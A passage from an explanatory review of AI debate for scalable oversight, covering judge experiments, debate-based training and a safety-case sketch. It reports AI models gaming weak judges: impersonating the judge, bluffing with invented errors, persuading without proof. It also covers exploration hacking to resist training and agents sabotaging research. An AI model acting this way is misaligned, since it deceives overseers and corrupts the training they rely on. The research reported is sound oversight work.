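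The judge did better because the honest program selected informative pixels, not because the judge itself had improved. Its remaining errors were mostly on a few digits. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. The honest program could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. A seemingly harmless rule about evidence can therefore make particular lies harder to refute.

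### Debates about short stories

The next tests used language. Most drew on QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. For each question, the experimenters usually kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired experienced writers to argue for each answer to questions about a story and to select short supporting passages. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some received nothing else, some also received the passages, and some received both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments had no clear benefit.

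The writers in that experiment had not responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and selected passages, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant. In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, but they did not have time to read it properly.

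Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story that the questions were about. Their 19 participants, mostly members of a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

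Debate had the largest advantage over consultancy when the consultant was lying. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The study is moderately strong evidence at best, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed in the meantime.

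When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the benefit disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when the AI consultant defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy looked safe because the consultant could not exploit the lack of an opponent. A developer who runs such a test on a system that is bad at misleading judges may wrongly conclude that an opponent is unnecessary.

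A few months later, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were AI models. They had models write 16 versions of each argument and used another model to select the most persuasive. The judges were either people or AI models, and again they could not read the story.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |
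| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

For AI judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and reading the whole story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges came close to the estimated result for people who had read the story.

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Similarly, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people in Michael and colleagues' experiments raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. This is probably the most encouraging finding from these years, because it suggests debate could become more useful as AI systems improve. But Khan and colleagues' models had been trained to be helpful and honest, so they may have been worse at defending lies than a deceptive system would be.

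### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without evidence hidden from the judge. They used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when they could not see the source text. When nothing was hidden, debate helped only some of the time.

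In another test, the AI systems chose which answer to defend. Judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage did not depend entirely on forcing the consultant to lie. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies.

Debate can help more easily when the evidence is hidden from the judge. If she has not read the story, even a mediocre debate can supply quotations with information she could not otherwise get. If she already has the text, a quotation only shows her where to look, and the debate has to improve her reasoning. The debaters can also talk her out of a correct answer she would have reached alone.

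The pattern fits the 2022 studies, in which selected passages helped hurried readers and arguments did not. It also fits the gains that Carro and colleagues found in October 2026 among people who knew little about the topics they judged. The positive results on stories hidden from the judge are weak evidence that debate would help someone like the official, who can see the whole study.

### Code, logic and mathematics in 2026

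Elasky's experiments, published in May 2026, address her situation more directly. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a weaker judge, who could see the problem and the whole solution, had to decide whether the solution was correct. Another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The experiments mainly compared this setup with open consultancy, where the first model defended its own solution. The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all of which a computer could mark.

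Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For wrong solutions, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected and the share of its rejections that were justified. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for right solutions. It penalises a judge who accepts everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, the average of 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

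Debate raised the score by 0.07 to 0.16 over consultancy in three of the five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. The team added three pairings, tested on mathematics problems, in a June post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In the table, "answer only" means the judge saw the solution but no argument.

| Task | Debater, then judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
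|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
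| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The team counts five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But that judge scored 0.750 with no argument, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, so debate undid the harm of one-sided persuasion but did not improve on the judge's unaided score. The gains in the first three rows are more convincing because judges also scored 15 to 19 points higher with debate than with the answer alone.

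The wording of the judge's instructions also changed the size of the benefit. For the larger Qwen pair on code, a simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In the three successful pairings from the May paper, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions they rejected. This is useful in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. A single critique worked about as well as the full debate, and judges gave the same verdict under both methods in 94% to 99% of cases.

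### What the critic and the judge each need

All the models in the May study were better at checking answers than at producing them, as models often are, but the critic did not help the judge in every pairing. The critic's advantage over the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones was a better predictor of success. Where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge at this, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment.

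The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky's team read a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, it had in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies, but in only 31% of full debates and 16% of cases with a single critique. Once a critic had spoken, it tended to summarise the dispute instead of investigating it.

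In the first version of the post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example of each outcome. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching arrangement of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to s. The solution rejected impossible requests only when s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the solution. With a critic, the judge learned that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest total was 5, and rejected the solution. The judge only had to check one inequality and one small case, without solving the whole problem.

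In the failed example, a program gave wrong results when n was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge made a table of checks, but filled in the row for n = 0 by assuming that the program treated zero as a special case. The program had no special case for zero and printed 4. The judge confidently dismissed a correct objection that it could have confirmed by reading a few lines of code.

The evidence that successful judges reach their verdicts independently is less clear than these examples suggest. Their scores were within three points of the critic's own score, as one would expect if they copied the critic's verdicts. The June post reports that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given type that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected because the critic probably makes mistakes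 on harder questions, but Elasky's team suspects that much of the judge's behaviour is "just rubber stamping".

A judge that copies an honest critic looks as good as the critic, but it offers no protection if the critic starts to lie. The critics in these tests could choose their side and had not been trained against this judge, so the tests do not establish how well the judge would handle a lying critic.

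A reader with experience of earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more answers and macro-F1 penalises uneven verdicts. The reader also objected that if the critic may agree, the method is more like an assisted grader than a contest. The team conceded that the critic was not a true adversary, and answered the first objection by reporting ordinary accuracy. On that measure, debate still led consultancy by 10.8 and 10.9 points on logic, 7.6 on code for the larger Qwen pair, and 5.0 and 2.5 in the two successful mathematics pairings. Debate therefore does help, but often by less than the macro-F1 results imply, and the experiment is better evidence for independent criticism than for competition.

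Most tests also guarantee that one side is right, so they cannot show how judges behave when both sides are wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges in that situation tend to endorse plausible arguments, and that debate transcripts make this worse.

### Does cooperation work better?

The collaborative method described earlier, in which two AI systems look for the source of their disagreement and may change their positions, did better than debate in July 2026 tests. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used graduate-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, 57.0% after double consultancy, 49.2% after debate and 19.6% on their own.

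Debate did no better than chance at helping the judges tell which model to believe. It still more than doubled their accuracy, but that was because a judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the two models had already narrowed them to two, one of which was right. Guessing between those two would have given 50%.

Collaboration has a similar weakness. The systems reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge in the main test accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. If both systems settle on the wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration did.

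The most useful result is that collaboration helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Like the failures in Elasky's experiments, this suggests that debate needs a judge who can follow and test the arguments. A judge who cannot may be better off asking the systems to agree on an answer, but then she relies on their honesty.

### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

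A method for supervising future AI systems should keep working as they get further ahead of their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both the judge and the debaters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but making both debaters stronger hardly changed how often the judge was fooled, because the debater arguing for the wrong answer and its opponent improved equally.

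Engels and colleagues tested debate as one of four oversight games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one it loses. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given rating gap between the overseer and the system it supervised, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate may have had an advantage because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and did not test what happens if they cooperate against the judge.

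Nearly all the language experiments let debaters write freely and had the judge weigh the whole transcript. The theoretical guarantees concern stricter protocols, in which the judge checks only one disputed step, so these results neither confirm nor refute the guarantees. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the looser format.

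### An audit before relying on debate

The results of these experiments differ enough that a developer should not assume debate will help with a new kind of question. Elasky and colleagues recommend first running a small audit on cases with known answers. A fuller audit that also draws on the other studies could go as follows.

1. Collect outputs of the kind the judge will assess, some sound and some flawed. Planted errors and old cases that experts have since settled both work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *FindTheFlaws*, offer a ready-made collection of annotated errors for this kind of research.
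2. Record the judge's verdict on each output alone, and separately record the critic's.
3. Record verdicts after open consultancy, after one critique and after a full debate, with a similar amount of text for each. Use different judges or different cases, so that nobody sees the same output twice.
4. Count flawed outputs accepted and sound outputs rejected as separate errors.
5. Read some of the transcripts to see whether the judge checked the critic's claims, particularly where the critic was wrong.

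Suppose the employment office tries this on 200 old studies, half of them flawed. Officials working alone accept 90 of the sound studies and 60 of the flawed ones, so they are right 65% of the time. After one critique, they accept 85 sound studies and 35 flawed ones, and are right 75% of the time.

Whether the critic improves overall accuracy depends on how many of the studies are flawed. If only 50 in every 1,000 real studies are flawed, the same officials would be right 87.5% of the time alone and 84% of the time with the critic. They would accept 12 or 13 fewer flawed studies but reject 47 or 48 more sound ones. That may be a good trade if a flawed study leads to a useless national programme, but a bad one if the office has to repeat every study it rejects. The office can weigh the two kinds of error if they are counted separately, but not from overall accuracy, which combines them.

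The office should also compare the officials' verdicts with the critic's own. If the critic alone is also right 75% of the time, and the officials followed it in 48 of the 50 cases it got wrong, the officials have added almost nothing. The office could test them further by having the critic make some objections that are deliberately false and easy to disprove. If officials accept these as readily as the real ones, they are not checking whether the objections are true.

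A small audit can detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, the office would need about 290 verdicts under each method if it used separate groups of cases. With 20 cases, it could easily mistake a chance difference for a benefit.

If the critics are no better than the judge, or the judge does not check what they say, extra rounds are unlikely to help. The office would do better to find a stronger critic, train the judge or give her evidence she can look up. If one critique works as well as a full debate, the office can skip the other rounds, at least while nobody is training the debaters against the judge.

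The office should keep mixing known cases into its work after the audit, because debaters can change. The clearest sign of trouble is a system that wins more often while its accuracy on those cases falls. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports an example from ten coding questions. The experimenters had a model write as many as 20 solutions and submitted the one most likely to persuade the judge. Without a critic, the model won more often as the number of attempts grew, but fewer of its winning solutions were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, though ten questions are too few to show that it would do so elsewhere.

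## Using verdicts to train a model

An employment office that audits its debates uses them to help an official decide. Irving and colleagues mainly intended the verdicts to serve as a reward signal, so that a model trained by debating a copy of itself would learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent's objections.

Training against a copy, known as self-play, also gives each debater an opponent of about its own strength. At first both argue badly, so a small improvement is enough to win. As the answers get better, the critic has to find subtler flaws, and the answers have to withstand those too. Irving and colleagues pointed out that self-play had produced very strong programs for Go and chess. They also warned that two debaters that have both become honest might lose the ability to answer lies, and then be beaten the first time an opponent tells one.

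In a post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues say they expect AI models to do most of the judging, because people cannot judge attempts at long tasks quickly enough for training. A single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The researchers expect developers to use today's models to reward the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

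The main hope is to stop training from rewarding misbehaviour by mistake. If a coding agent repeatedly earns reward by altering the tests it is meant to pass, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. If a critic exposed the altered tests, the agent would not earn that reward.

### One training step

Kenton's team trained one model in two roles, with different instructions for each. A step works roughly as follows.

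1. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution, as the proposer.
2. The same model, now as the critic, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and gives eight separate verdicts.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in favour of the solution. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

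The algorithm has to compare several attempts at the same turn. Suppose four solutions to one problem score 0.875, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.25, an average of about 0.56. A common method makes the two solutions above the average more likely and the two below it less likely. To train the critic, the algorithm keeps one solution fixed and samples several critiques of it. If the solution scores 0.75 after one critique and 0.25 after another, the critiques score 0.25 and 0.75, and the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the second.

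Training uses the judge's verdicts without checking them against the correct answer. If the judge rejects a correct solution because of a clever but false objection, training discourages the solution and encourages the objection.

### Early training with assigned sides

The first attempts at such training used the short-story questions described earlier, in which the judge cannot read the story. Work published in 2023 did not find a significant gain in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to report one.

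Llama3-8B, a fairly small open model, was trained to defend whichever answer it was given. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained further on human verdicts from earlier debates. Before that further training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

For each debate, Arnesen's team compared two speeches for the same side and estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. They converted the two estimates into a target probability for preferring the first speech, using the same formula that Christiano's reward model uses for video clips. If the estimates are 80% and 60%, and the researchers multiply them by 10 to set the scale, the target is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Recording only which speech was better would be simpler, but it would treat a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike.

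Training the model to debate made the judge right about 4 percentage points more often when two copies of the model debated each other. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. But most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge could read consultants for both answers side by side, so replies to the opponent explain only a small part of that lead.

The debaters in this study could not choose their answers, so the study measured whether trained debaters help a judge. It could not measure whether debate teaches a model to answer correctly.

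### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues addressed that second question in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, much as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it.

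The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and each had a known answer. The researchers hid these answers from the judge and used them to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, so the judge saw only the solution. In a third condition, they replaced the judge with the known answers to estimate the best result they could expect.

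Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose at first and then fell. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The model also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems to be flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

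To track the judge's reliability, Kenton's team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

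For the hypothetical judge whose approval rate rose from 69% to 87% while accuracy did not change, this measure would fall from 0.69 to 0.14. In the experiment, it fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. With a critic, the model's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

The peak accuracies were close together. The model reached 74.74% with debate, 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% when it trained on the known answers. Debate therefore gained 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, which is the 45% that the researchers report.

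This percentage is uncertain because it comes from three runs without a critic, four with debate and only one with the known answers. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that single run had peaked one point higher, or 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they call such figures overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

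The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak. The researchers found each peak by using the known answers, which a developer would not have on the tasks that debate is meant for. A developer training a model without a critic therefore could not tell when to stop and might continue long after accuracy had started to fall.

Some of that steadiness might come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A run without a critic, slowed in the same way, would show how much of the benefit comes from the debate.

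Two simpler remedies did worse than using no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

The team also repeated the training on a fifth of the problems. Without a critic, the model still learned to persuade the judge on new problems, but its mathematical skill carried over less well. A trick that fools the judge probably works on many problems, while a method of proof may work on only a few. Training on even a few tasks with an easily fooled judge could therefore teach a model bad habits that it uses on other tasks.

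### Weak judges and models told to mislead

In the main experiment, the judge could solve many of the problems without help. Kenton's team then made it more dependent on the debaters by preventing it from reasoning at length and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge's reliability fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and slowest when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the model's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. A rebuttal had not helped the stronger judge in preliminary tests.

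Neither side argued well. The critic relied on bluffs, including false claims that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the extra round seems to have helped because it drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Early in training it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. Evidently it could win more easily with right answers than with convincing wrong ones. As before, the judge stayed more reliable when there was a critic.

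The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often believed it, yet the proposer's peak accuracy hardly fell. The researchers call all this a relatively mild test. A model can easily unlearn an instruction when following it lowers its reward, but a dishonest habit acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

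### When the critic wins too easily

All of these results depend on a limit on the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, which swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If every solution loses, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from the reward which solutions are right.

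The critic has a built-in advantage because it reads the solution before it writes. It needs only one objection that works on this judge, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. Kenton's team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit, and found similar training and peak accuracy under all three. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the debates, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

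These limits also leave an honest critic less room to explain a complicated flaw. The researchers accept this drawback and conclude that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

They are less troubled by the critic's dishonesty in itself. Their post compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the truth, and notes that the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. Their view is reasonable as long as the judge can still tell a real flaw from a forceful but unfounded objection. It is less reassuring when one model plays both roles, since the model the developer keeps has also been trained to argue regardless of the truth.

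Part of the difficulty may lie with the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to assess solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct assessments, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

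Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment of similar design, which used an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems. The model could already solve most of these, so the experimenters seem to have weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The proposer's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

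A model can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, the judge's verdict is correct just 42.5% of the time. But a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. The danger is that the critic keeps making the judge more suspicious until right and wrong solutions earn the same reward. A developer without known answers to check the verdicts against could easily miss this.

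### Does the critic need training?

A developer could avoid teaching the critic to bluff by leaving it untrained. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by Gould and colleagues, suggests that the developer may lose little by doing so. Instead of training a model, the team selected its most persuasive outputs. Selecting outputs cannot teach a model anything new, but it indicates what training would reward, with fewer resources than training itself.

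For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to about 52,500 responses and cost roughly $500. To simulate stronger training, they calculated the effect of drawing n of the 50 solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated highest. The top-rated solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and a chance of 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, when n is 10. They applied the same calculation to the critiques, keeping the ones that most lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

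The 28 test questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic helped with the proofs, as it did with the programming questions described earlier. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant further difference. A rebuttal raised accuracy further in programming and the puzzles but lowered it for the proofs, where giving the model more room to think worked better than debate.

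Stronger critiques helped on some programming questions but not others. They helped when the critic was barely able to find an example on which the program failed, because selection could then pick out the few attempts that found one. When the critic could never find such an example, selection favoured whatever else persuaded the judge.

Even successful critiques could be unreliable. One question concerned the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For the smallest interesting case, two points attached to a central starting point, the program gave 6, and a critic claimed the correct answer was 4. The judge rightly rejected the program, but the critic's proof was also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one outer point and reaching the other takes four more steps on average.

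Kenton's team reached a different conclusion about untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train both sides together. The two findings may be compatible, because Gould and colleagues selected outputs separately for each question, so their proposer could not learn a trick that works on all of them. In full training, a proposer could learn such a trick, and a fixed critic might not expose it. Gould and colleagues also used too few questions to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics.

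Researchers have done much less to train models on the stricter protocols from the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with a very small, one-billion-parameter model and report that both sides ended up using uninformative strategies. This result is weak evidence about larger models. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and they trained it on correct labels from a stronger model instead of using the protocol's own scoring.

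### Rewarding objections only if they are real

A critic makes false objections because it gets the same reward for them as for true ones if the judge accepts them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, removed that incentive by adding a second critic to check the first. Their system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can verify step by step.

Training began with proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A model called the verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so it received a reward of 0.5 for predicting 0.5 on a proof they had scored 0.

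A verifier could still receive full reward by giving the right score while inventing the flaws it listed. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's lists, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw might receive nothing.

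The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce whatever the meta-verifier rates highly, even where the analysis is no better. The finished system's results are stronger evidence. Human experts gave its best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, 118 of 120 points.

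The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. The proof determined 76% of its reward and the assessment 24%. If a proof was worthless, the model could earn 0.24 by identifying the flaws and giving itself a score of 0, but it earned nothing if it claimed that the proof was complete. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. This gave the model a reason to find and fix errors before submitting.

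As the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues let the system produce its own training labels. It assessed each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported flaws. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof was labelled complete. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if every copy of the verifier missed a flaw, the flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as correct.

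This is not a debate in the 2018 sense, because the verifier gains nothing when a proof fails. It is rewarded for agreeing with experts, so it has no incentive to nitpick. But the method needs reliable expert scores to start from, which mathematicians can supply for competition proofs. To use it on the official's job-training study, somebody would first have to collect many similar studies whose faults experts had already established.

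### Use by developers

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its released models with debate, though a brief mention in a long technical report would be easy to miss. Google DeepMind has published the most thorough training experiment. It presents the work as research and does not mention any use in products in its post.

One obstacle may be that debate took more training steps to reach its best accuracy and makes the software more complicated. A single model that plays both roles may also learn each one less well, while two separate models would need twice the memory.

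The larger obstacle is that most results so far come from tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers can train on those answers directly. Debate would be more useful for long reports, research plans and other fuzzy tasks, where a persuasive wrong answer may be harder for the judge to reject. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing this by training small models with a small judge and using a much stronger model, which takes no part in the training, in place of a known correct answer.

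## What a correct verdict does and does not guarantee

Even if debate worked on these harder tasks too, and the judge nearly always ruled for the right answer, a developer would still have to decide whether the trained system is safe to use. Each verdict covers one answer to one question. A system in use makes thousands of decisions, most of which nobody looks at, and it may behave differently after training.

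### A safety case for a research agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a possible safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the risk that the agent might sabotage the research by faking data or hiding errors in its code, and that the company might then rely on false results.

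The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer. It works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, helps staff plan their research. That copy needs a separate safety argument, because it could do harm by misleading or manipulating the staff.

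Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game answers correctly in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

They concede that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and use it mainly to identify the research that is missing.

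### Agents that hold back in training

To show that the agent plays well, a developer would need a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium, and evidence that further training brings little improvement.

But training can also level off because a model avoids its best arguments. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model tries. Suppose a critic could make a decisive objection but raises it only once in a million critiques. A training run with 100,000 critiques has about a 10% chance of including the objection, so training will probably never reward it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids arguments strategically, to influence how training changes it.

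In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that withheld effort and successfully resisted training. The researchers could detect these simple cases, but they also found that leading models can reason about withholding effort when they know enough about their training. OpenAI reports a related difficulty from late in one training process, when a model's reasoning about its situation sometimes became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

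Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get one. They suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing near its best. This test could mislead the developer if the opponent also holds back. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best as a minimum standard for the trained model.

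The researchers consider this a better-defined problem than detecting whether a model is secretly scheming, because it concerns a measurable reward. But the guarantee is only as useful as the reward. If the judge rewards the wrong answers, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to exploit her.

### From winning debates to correct answers

Developers cannot check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure in which human judgement, or a simulation of it, settles every branch of the tree of possible arguments. This procedure is far too large to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

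A proof could support the first part, provided the protocol withstands obfuscated arguments. The second part is harder to support, because an argument can pass every local check and still be wrong. Suppose "safe" means in one step that a model passed its tests, and in another that the model cannot cause serious harm. A judge who sees only one step at a time may accept both. Cross-examination can catch this kind of inconsistency, but the prover-estimator protocol in the safety case does not. Some true conclusions may also have no step-by-step justification that people could check.

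The developer must then show that the judges are reliable. Trial debates with known answers would help, although good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to AI research. The safety case also uses a model to simulate human judges, and that model might predict their verdicts badly or deliberately misreport them. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate affected people and AI judges differently, so a developer should not assume that a model will respond to debate as people do. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

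### Keeping the agent honest in use

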